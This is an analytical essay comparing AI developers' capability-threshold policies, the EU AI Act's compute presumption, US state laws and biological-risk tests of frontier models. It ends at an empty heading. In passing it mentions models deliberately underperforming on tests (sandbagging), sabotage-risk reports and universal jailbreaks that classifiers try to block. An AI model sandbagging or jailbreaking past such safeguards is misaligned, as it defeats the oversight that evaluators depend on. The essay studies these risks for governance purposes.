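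OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests a model may have reached a capability level. It can follow these with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or probing by experts. OpenAI wants tests with high precision (in the US Weather Service's terms, a low false alarm ratio) and high recall (a high probability of detection), but it sets no target for either.

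OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive. The scores alone don't determine the finding, because the group also considers how good the tests were. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. If a model may be sandbagging, the company plans either to find a test method that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's true score.

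The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members to one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but neither is required to examine each one.

OpenAI's framework has few provisions for acting before a level is confirmed. If a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, OpenAI will start work on safeguards without waiting for a formal finding. If staff put the chance of a crossing at 40%, few people would call it either likely or unlikely. OpenAI would then have no duty even to start work, whereas version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy would have required Anthropic to apply its safeguards because a crossing was not unlikely. In the earlier invented example, provisional measures were worthwhile once that chance reached about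 7%.

OpenAI has acted earlier than this text requires. Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025) that by December 2025 the company was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, OpenAI cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical cyber threshold. *Path to Astra* reported in September that OpenAI believed Astra did meet it. These two statements amount to a provisional declaration followed by a confirmation, although the framework has no term for either.

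Astra also exposed a gap in the rules. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still doing so when the preliminary evidence on Astra arrived. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the document dated back to 2023, and the company was rewriting it as OpenAI's models approached or crossed its thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. When one measure adds that much overhead, a developer has a strong interest in knowing whether an alarm is false.

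OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), whether or not the model has reached a threshold. Ideally, they would produce a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those that aviation and nuclear companies produce. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and was still writing the framework for it at the time.

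OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before the model can advance. During research, staff keep it in a sandbox. When employees begin to use it, they test whether it behaves as intended and monitor it closely. When customers get access, the company adds protections against misuse at scale.

Reviews like these reduce the damage from a missed threshold crossing, because a model gets some protection at each stage even if nobody has noticed what it can do. Thresholds are still needed, because a reviewer has to decide how strong the sandbox or the monitoring should be, and that depends on the model's abilities.

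### Early warnings at Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, uses early-warning thresholds most explicitly. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024 and revised in February and September 2025, names "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company runs early-warning tests for these levels and sets an alert threshold that is triggered when a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

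An alert is therefore a forecast. After an alert, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The alert doesn't require the company to treat the model as if it had reached that level, which is the main difference from Anthropic's 2025 rule.

The size of the safety buffer should depend on how fast models improve and how often the company tests them. Suppose, for example, that scores on a cyber test rise by 3 points a month, that the company tests every four months, and that users can add 6 points after release with better prompts and tools. The alert has to go off at least 18 points below the critical score (12 for progress between tests and 6 for gains by users). If progress doubles to 6 points a month, the buffer must grow to 30 points, or the company must test every two months.

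Google DeepMind's framework follows this logic without the numbers. In 2024 the company aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 versions give no such figures but let the company test more often or move the alert threshold if progress makes the buffer too small. The harder problem is that the critical level is defined in terms of help with real attacks, and nobody knows which test score corresponds to it. A company can therefore measure how far a model is above the alert threshold without knowing how far it is below the critical level.

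In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's Gemini family of models, had reached the alert threshold for the company's first critical cyber level but not the level itself. The company thought that revised versions might reach it within a few months, and sped up its work on safeguards. That August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer on each problem, reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In November, the company found that Gemini 3 Pro had also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level.

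That doesn't make the first cyber alert a false alarm, since it meant only that a later model *might* reach the level. But once every new model sets off the same alert, the alert adds no information, and only the expert assessment that follows can determine whether a model has reached the level. The company then needs a harder test with an alert threshold closer to the critical level.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, also sets out a two-step assessment. In the first step, the "leading indicator assessment", the company uses benchmarks to look for signs that a model may have dangerous abilities in weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action. It repeats this step during training, after training and before deployment. A model that shows such signs gets a deeper assessment, in which evaluators try to draw out its full abilities and rate the risk as low, medium,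 high or critical.

The developer in the earlier example introduced provisional measures as soon as its screening test came back positive. At Microsoft, a positive first result leads only to more testing, and the added safeguards depend on the resulting rating. Waiting for that rating does little harm if the model is still in the laboratory and the deeper assessment is quick. If staff are already using the model widely, they are exposed in the meantime to any dangerous capabilities it has.

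### The policies compared

None of the five sets of threshold rules in the table includes a numerical confidence level for declaring a crossing, a deadline for confirming it, or a rule for withdrawing the declaration. Anthropic's one-month target, which applied to the first decision, was the closest to a deadline.

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Microsoft, 2025 |
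|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that triggers it | No convincing case that the model is far enough below the threshold | The company's judgment, explained in Risk Reports | Automated tests, sometimes followed by deep dives | A test score at the alert threshold, then expert assessment | Benchmark results, then a deeper assessment |
| How sure | Safeguards unless a crossing is "unlikely" | A "strong argument" that harm won't become significantly more likely (recommended) | Overall judgment; preparation begins when a crossing "appears likely" | An alert when a model may reach the level before the next tests | Overall judgment |
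| Measures | ASL-3 protections or an interim equivalent | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for weapons; regular reports | High: safeguards, mostly before release. Critical: safeguards during development, or a halt | A response plan | Further review and safeguards before release |
| Who confirms, and when | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; no deadline | The company, with some outside review; reports every 3–6 months | Chief executive or delegate, on a group's advice; no deadline | Company governance bodies; no deadline | Executives or their delegates; no deadline |
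| How withdrawal works | No rule | No rule, though each report is a new assessment | No rule | No rule | No rule |

The missing confidence level is the easiest omission to excuse, because a precise number would suggest more knowledge than anyone has, and "unlikely" at least indicates a low probability. But the word is as vague as "provisional", so two honest executives could reach opposite decisions about the same model. A range such as "below about 10%" would narrow the disagreement without implying precision.

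The policies' lack of deadlines and withdrawal rules is harder to explain, because neither depends on better science. A company could promise to report within six months whether a provisional declaration still stood, even if it could only say that it didn't know. It could also name in advance the test result that would lead it to withdraw the declaration.

Two of the policies contain another basis for relaxing safeguards. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, find that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, under which the company would also have argued to the US government for regulation. Under either clause, the company could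 relax its safeguards while still believing that its model had crossed the threshold, so doing this would not be a withdrawal of the declaration.

### Redefining a threshold as models approach it

A company that writes its own thresholds can also change them. If it does so whenever a model comes close, the thresholds never constrain it, and a rule-out standard achieves little because the company can change what it has to rule out. The usual reply is that the early definitions were too crude to apply because companies wrote them before any model was close to the thresholds. On this view, companies learned which words were ambiguous and which tests measured the wrong thing only when they tried to use them.

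The timing of a change doesn't show which of these accounts is right. Companies notice that a definition is vague when a model gets close enough for the vagueness to matter, so changes would be expected at that point under either account. It is more useful to ask whether the new threshold is higher than the old one, whether it is clearer, what happened to the duties attached to it, and whether the company kept reporting results under the old wording.

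Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research is a good test because the company recorded its difficulties with the threshold just before changing it. The wording developed as follows.

| Version | A model or its effects cross the threshold when |
|---|---|
| 2.2, lower level | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
| 2.2, upper level | Effective training compute grows, or looks set to grow, about 1,000-fold in a year |
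| 3.0 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation |

The figure of 1,000 came from an estimate that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years of that growth is 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000.

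On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower level. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy took effect without the lower level.

The remaining threshold was much higher. A model could replace one junior researcher, and so cross the old lower level, while remaining well below the new threshold of doubling the pace of the whole field. This counts in favour of the objection. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could no longer rule out that its next model had reached the lower level, it would have had to treat the model as having crossed it. After the rewrite, Anthropic no longer had to determine whether a model had reached that level.

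The new wording wasn't obviously clearer either. Within six weeks Anthropic had to explain it, because readers couldn't tell whether "two years of progress in one" meant doubling the growth of AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) specifies that it means the growth of capabilities. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double the pace.

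Version 3.1 also changed the baseline. Version 3.0 compared progress with that of 2018 to 2024, which anyone can study. Anthropic now compares it with the pace it would expect if AI systems contributed little to AI research. Nobody can observe that pace, and estimates of it will become less certain as AI systems do more of the work. However, version 3.1 requires only that automation plausibly caused much of the speed-up, which makes a declaration easier. Anthropic described the rewording as a clarification that didn't significantly change the policy, which is fair for the meaning of "double" but less so for the baseline.

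The reply is stronger on the duties attached to the threshold, because Anthropic kept most of them when it dropped the threshold itself. Reaching the lower level would have required Anthropic to have ASL-3 security and to publish an argument that it had dealt with the risks of models pursuing goals of their own. It already had ASL-3 security, and it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Version 3.0 made similar reporting routine through the Risk Reports.

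The old definition was also crude. It didn't specify which of a junior researcher's tasks counted or how much supervision the model could have. But replacing an entire research staff raises the same questions on a larger scale. If vagueness had been the only problem, Anthropic could have listed the tasks and kept the level. It could also have kept reporting against the old wording alongside the new, as NOAA does with its old El Niño index. As it is, outsiders can't tell from the policy whether later models crossed the 2025 threshold. In this case the objection seems to me the stronger of the two, though the practical loss was modest.

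Anthropic's wider record is more mixed. Besides dropping the sixfold buffer, in October 2024 it downgraded its threshold for models that can copy and sustain themselves to a checkpoint, because it decided that the abilities it first described didn't call for ASL-3. In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The threshold stayed the same, but the safeguard it required became easier to meet. Anthropic also added thresholds for research automation, advanced weapons programmes and sabotage, however, which a company interested only in avoiding its own rules would have had little reason to do.

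One remedy is to replace each company's own definitions with common standards. In December 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed standards that would require companies to prove their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would base the limits on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text) and other tests.

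A number like that is harder to reinterpret than "an entry-level researcher". But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories and misses the gains models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. The limits could move as confidence in safety methods grows. InfoCom reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce them and what role governments would play.

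## Presumption, rebuttal and designation in AI law

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are mainly models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Regulators can't observe this directly, so the Act uses the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. It presumes that a general-purpose model has such "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The model therefore starts out as "treated as crossed", and the developer (the "provider" in the Act) must carry out the extra duties unless it persuades the European Commission that the presumption is wrong.

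The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this procedure. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the amended text, still gives the limit as 10²⁵. The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have at least three months to object, whereas a company can reword its own threshold without such a check.

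### From notice to decision

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Because providers reserve computing power well in advance, the European Commission (2025) expects them to estimate the total they will use before the main training run starts. The first notice therefore usually contains a forecast for a model that doesn't exist yet. The provider must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain its method.

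With the notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. It can submit actual or forecast benchmark results and details of the model's design and training data. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe. It considers that a model with high-impact capabilities poses systemic risk even with safeguards in place, so the presumption works as a capability threshold despite its name.

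The provider bears the burden of proof, but how much it must prove is unclear. Under Article 52, it must "demonstrate" that the model doesn't present systemic risks. The Commission's guidelines require arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, which suggests that obvious doubt would be enough. Neither wording gives a probability. If a provider's forecasts showed that the presumption was only slightly more likely than not to be wrong, the provider would probably fail under both.

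If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments against the presumption, its guidelines describe the model as "confirmed" to have systemic risk. This is weaker than confirmation based on new evidence, because the provider has only failed to rebut the presumption and the model may not have been tested.

If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if it learns that the information it gave was seriously wrong, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. The Act therefore has written rules for lifting the extra duties and for reversing that decision, which the company policies lack.

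Like those policies, Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision. But the provider's duties continue while it contests the presumption, so a delay costs the provider money without leaving the public less protected.

### One training run, date by date

Suppose a company plans a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, at a steady 2 × 10²³ a day, and finishes its estimate on 4 January 2027.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the company must do |
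|---|---|---|
| 4 January | It learns that the run will pass the limit | Prepare its notice |
| 18 January | The two weeks end | Have notified the Commission, with any arguments against the presumption |
| 1 February | Training starts | Nothing further under the systemic-risk rules |
| 23 March | The running total passes 10²⁵ | Begin the extra duties |
| 15 April | The Commission rejects its arguments | Continue those duties |
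| 1 June | Training ends | Continue those duties |
| 1 July | It releases the model in the EU | Have its technical documentation, copyright policy and public summary of training data ready |

The extra duties require the company to test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure from attackers. They begin in the middle of training, more than three months before release. If the Commission had accepted the company's arguments on 15 April, the duties would have ended after 23 days.

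The company must present its arguments by 18 January, before it has a model to test, so it can rely only on forecasts and what it knows about earlier models. The Commission's power to reverse an acceptance is important because results in June could show that the forecasts were too low.

If the company never notified the Commission, it could designate the model on its own initiative and fine the company, and the duties would still date from 23 March. Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). Providers of models on sale before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2025).

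### Training compute as a proxy

Training compute has two advantages over test results. A company knows roughly how much compute it will use months before anyone can test the model, and a model can't lower the figure by deliberately underperforming on tests.

Training compute is also fairly easy to calculate. Mayer Brown describes two methods from the Commission's guidelines: tracking processor use, or working out the number of operations from the model's design. For the second, engineers often multiply the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six.

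The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. Errors of this size can change the outcome only when the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, and leading developers now train well above that range.

The Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for ability, and two models show why. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. With 405 billion parameters, that comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the limit. DeepSeek's V3, released five months later, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the limit. Yet V3 did better than Llama on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek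 reported.

On those results, the presumption covers the weaker model but not the stronger one. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks, and they don't measure dangerous abilities directly, but the gap in compute is more than elevenfold. The comparison also leaves out improvements after training, when a developer can often get better answers from a model by letting it work longer on each problem, without adding to its training compute.

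A fixed limit also becomes less accurate over time, and the direction of the error depends on what the limit is for. If algorithms become 2.8 times more efficient each year, as Anthropic estimated, then after three years a developer could match an older model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 4.6 × 10²³. A limit meant to catch a fixed ability, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon, will miss more and more models that have it.

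But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission says that this level will move. If the leading developers had started at the limit and increased their compute 4.2-fold a year, the rate Anthropic estimates, they would be using 74 times as much after three years, and a new model just above the limit would probably be far behind theirs. The limit will therefore cover more and more models that do not meet the Act's own definition.

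Raising the limit would reduce these false alarms but exempt more models with the fixed abilities that people fear, so no single compute figure can solve both problems. There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of how often the limit misclassifies models in either direction. Producing one would require an agreed measure of high-impact capabilities, which the Commission has yet to specify.

The Act avoids one kind of false alarm without requiring a rebuttal. The presumption covers only general-purpose models, so it doesn't apply to a model that only forecasts the weather or plays chess, however much compute its training used.

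The proxy is crude, but this matters less because the measures it triggers are moderate. The extra duties cost money but don't by themselves stop a company from releasing its model, and the required testing produces some of the evidence the proxy doesn't provide.

### Designation and qualified alerts

The Act lets the Commission designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk whatever its training compute, to cover models that the presumption misses. The criteria listed by the European Commission include the model's number of users, its scalability, its access to tools, and evaluations of its abilities. The number of users matters because a widely used model can do widespread harm even if its abilities are unremarkable. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation.

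The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. It can issue an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members to issue one, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.

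An alert requires only suspicion, which is a low standard, and its effects are correspondingly small. It puts no duties on the provider, and the Commission can decide whether to investigate. This resembles the investigation stage of Japan's Nankai Trough system. But the panel has less power than the famine review committee, because the Commission makes the final decision.

The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, giving "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A company that releases a new model every ten weeks would have released two successors before it could make its first request.

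Article 52 gives this right only to providers of models that the Commission designated on those criteria. A provider whose model is covered because of its compute can present arguments with its notice, but the article gives it no later chance to do so, even though the model will fall further behind the leading models every year.

The Commission gained enforcement powers over these providers on 2 August 2026. On 29 August its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, cash.ch reports. But by October there was no public sign that the Commission had designated a model or accepted a rebuttal, or that the panel had issued a qualified alert.

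The lack of known rebuttals is weak evidence of the proxy's accuracy. To rebut the presumption, a company with a leading model would have to argue that its product isn't among the most advanced, which could hurt its marketing. A successful rebuttal could also go unnoticed. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a model whose provider had rebutted the presumption would be missing from it, just like one that never reached the threshold. Outsiders could count false alarms only if the Commission also published the rebuttals it accepted.

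Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, has suggested that companies' warnings about AI's dangers could be partly marketing. She also said that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, according to cash.ch. Companies would be less willing to make provisional declarations if regulators treated them as a reason to block a release. The compute rule largely avoids this problem, because a provider can report passing 10²⁵ operations without saying that its model is dangerous.

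### California and New York

The two main US state laws leave developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous capability. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU limit. Its main duties fall on developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Compute determines which companies the law covers but creates no legal presumption about what their models can do.

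SB 53 requires these large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and assess whether a model has reached them. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They can still raise a threshold as their models approach it, but after any material change to the framework they have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

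Amendments made New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, similar in design to California's law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the amendments removed this ban. It would have given courts a standard to interpret, though not a numerical one.

Neither law sets a standard of proof for deciding that a model has crossed a threshold. California defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This definition is fairly precise about severity, but it doesn't specify how likely the harm must be or how sure a developer must be that its model lacks the ability to cause it.

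The standard of proof is therefore whatever the developer has written in its own framework. A company that adopts a rule-out standard has to follow it and can be fined if it doesn't. If it promises only to use its overall judgment, there is very little a court could enforce. Developers therefore have a legal reason to keep their frameworks vague. Under the EU's presumption, a provider gains nothing from vagueness, because its duties apply until it makes a convincing case against them.

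## Biological and chemical thresholds: proxy tests and trials with people

The best-documented provisional declarations about AI models concern biological weapons. Anthropic made one for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI made one for ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies relied on proxy evidence.

### What each kind of evidence leaves out

In a knowledge test, a model answers written questions, and graders often compare its score with human experts' scores. These tests are cheap, and developers can repeat them on every new model. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight developers' biological tests. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

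A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't answer the questions probably can't help an attacker much, but a high score is harder to interpret. Leading models had already beaten the experts on most of the public question sets, and a test that every new model passes can't be used to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Ho and Berg consider a set on troubleshooting virology experiments the most informative of the three most common sets, because it covers know-how that is hard to find in print. Expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on it. But even a high score on that test doesn't show that a novice could put the answers to use.

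In expert red-teaming, biosecurity specialists question a model, often for days, and judge how much it would help an attacker. They can press it on vague answers and spot small mistakes that would ruin an attempt. But experts know what to ask and which answers to distrust, and a novice may not. The result also depends on the opinions of a few people, and Ho and Berg complain that developers often don't disclose who those people were.

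Uplift trials match the wording of the thresholds most closely. In many biological trials, however, participants only write a plan. These trials do not test manual laboratory skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory, two obstacles that sceptics of AI-assisted attacks emphasise.

A trial in a real laboratory would measure manual skill, but Ho and Berg warn that its results could mislead. They would overstate the danger if the organisers supplied equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, and understate it if the volunteers had less time than a real attacker or gave up sooner.

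### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic divided its tests into "rule-out" tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, and "rule-in" tests, which can show that it is above one. Most were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests are harder to run and typically need trials with people. The table gives the main results for Opus 4 and for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released with it.

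| Test | Anthropic's limit | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial: planning to acquire a weapon | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control score; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Expert red-teaming | The experts' judgment | Substantially more risk at some steps | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |
| Long virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
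| Long virology task 2 | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology troubleshooting questions | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| General laboratory questions | Human level on all four parts | Three parts | Close on three parts |

In the uplift trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan. One group had only the internet, and the others also had Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 without safeguards. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave the internet group an average of 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Every participant made at least one mistake that the graders classed as a critical failure.

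Opus 4's result, 2.53 times the control score, was within Anthropic's limit. The company still thought it was too close to rule out a crossing, and the small group sizes support that caution. Anthropic reports each average with a range of plus or minus 11 to 13 percentage points but does not say what the range represents. Even if it is only the spread between individual participants, which would leave the least uncertainty, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.6.

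The trial probably couldn't have confirmed a crossing either. Unless scores could exceed 100%, it could only clear a model or leave the question open. Ho and Berg point out that five times a control score of 25% is 125%. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* raises the same objection and quotes a reply conceding that the measure is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". Anthropic's alternative limit was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, because a score that starts at 25% can rise by at most 75 points.

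Anthropic used considerable judgment in ruling out that Sonnet 4 had crossed the threshold. The model scored in the middle zone on both long virology tasks, where Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation. The company cleared it based on the red-teaming and the uplift trial, although the trial had used an earlier and probably weaker version. A requirement to pass every rule-out test would have put both models under ASL-3.

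Anthropic announced the ASL-3 measures for Opus 4 as "a precautionary and provisional action". In Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out". He also said in the interview that Anthropic's modelling suggested a user might be able to synthesise something like COVID. On its own, that second remark would make the declaration sound much closer to a finding.

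Anthropic had reasons for the safeguards besides the test results. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to put stronger protections on its next top model even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them in place early and expected to improve them through use. Opus 4 might well have had the same protections with somewhat lower scores, so the case is weaker evidence of how much proof Anthropic needed before acting.

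Ho and Berg concluded that existing tests gave no strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified, because the tests also couldn't rule this out. The two conclusions are compatible under a standard that requires ruling out the risk.

### ChatGPT agent in July 2025

ChatGPT agent is a version of OpenAI's chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as having reached the High threshold for biology and chemistry. The company called this a precaution and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

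That is the same status as Opus 4, "treated as crossed", but OpenAI had no rule-out standard, so it was more cautious than its framework required. OpenAI also had less public evidence from trials with people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that month and listed a trial only for Anthropic.

### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The company therefore concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get round a model's safeguards on almost any question. Its main defence was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find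 jailbreaks, hired firms to look for them on public forums and black markets, and exempted some organisations after vetting them.

Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to make the model harder to steal. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, the limit would make copying them slower and give staff more time to notice a theft.

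Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic said that the classifiers would require "moderate" extra computing and would inevitably block some legitimate requests. It didn't publish figures for either. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the nearest figures, which are for an earlier research version. That version increased computing by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

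The next generation of classifiers needed far less computing. Its first stage is a quick check that sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a slower classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% in a December 2025 trial on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of false alarms is lower. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a consistent figure of 3.5% of the old system's overhead, which was 23.7%, so the new overhead is about 0.8%.

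The average refusal rate over all traffic is a poor measure of the effect on the people most affected. If one request in 1,000 came from biologists and all the refusals were of their requests, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the classifiers refused half of them. Exemptions reduce this burden somewhat. By February 2026, one large life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also had them, as did government customers with security clearances.

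Anthropic had said that it might turn off the ASL-3 measures if it found that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. But once the computing power they required had fallen more than twentyfold, the company had little to gain from finding out whether it had.

### Neither confirmed nor withdrawn

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a verdict on Opus 4. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which covers an updated version of the model, begins its biological section with tests for ruling out the next level, ASL-4, followed by "additional" automated tests for ASL-3.

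The question was still open nine months after the launch. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that its models under ASL-3 protections "potentially do meet" the threshold, and that it was highly uncertain about this. It had not repeated the uplift trial on its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, so it reported the 2025 result for Opus 4 instead.

The report also explains why. Since the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic had required ASL-3 for every model whose general capabilities were similar or greater, as measured by automated tests. It reserved the expensive trials for less capable models, where the result could decide which safeguards applied. This is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, but it meant that Anthropic was no longer collecting evidence that could lead it to confirm or withdraw its declaration. It was using Opus 4 as the standard for later models, although nobody had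 established which side of the threshold Opus 4 was on.

Meanwhile, Anthropic's best automated scores on the two long virology tasks had risen to 89% (from Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 91%, both above the 80% it had set as its rule-in limit. Yet the finding stayed at "potentially". Anthropic argued that it could not tell from such scores how much real help a model would give an attacker on a project lasting months, partly because experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters. That doubt is reasonable, but it applied just as much when Anthropic chose the 80% limit.

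Anthropic changed its language in its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, stating that the model met CB-1, its current name for the threshold on known chemical and biological weapons. It has treated later top models, including Mythos 5.1, the same way.

This doesn't settle the question about Opus 4. Mythos 5 came out a year later and was much more capable, so the first crossing could have happened with Opus 4 or any of several models in between. The thresholds also differ in scope, since the 2025 version included nuclear and radiological weapons and CB-1 is limited to weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A record of provisional declarations would have to list Opus 4 as unresolved.

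### A randomised trial in the laboratory

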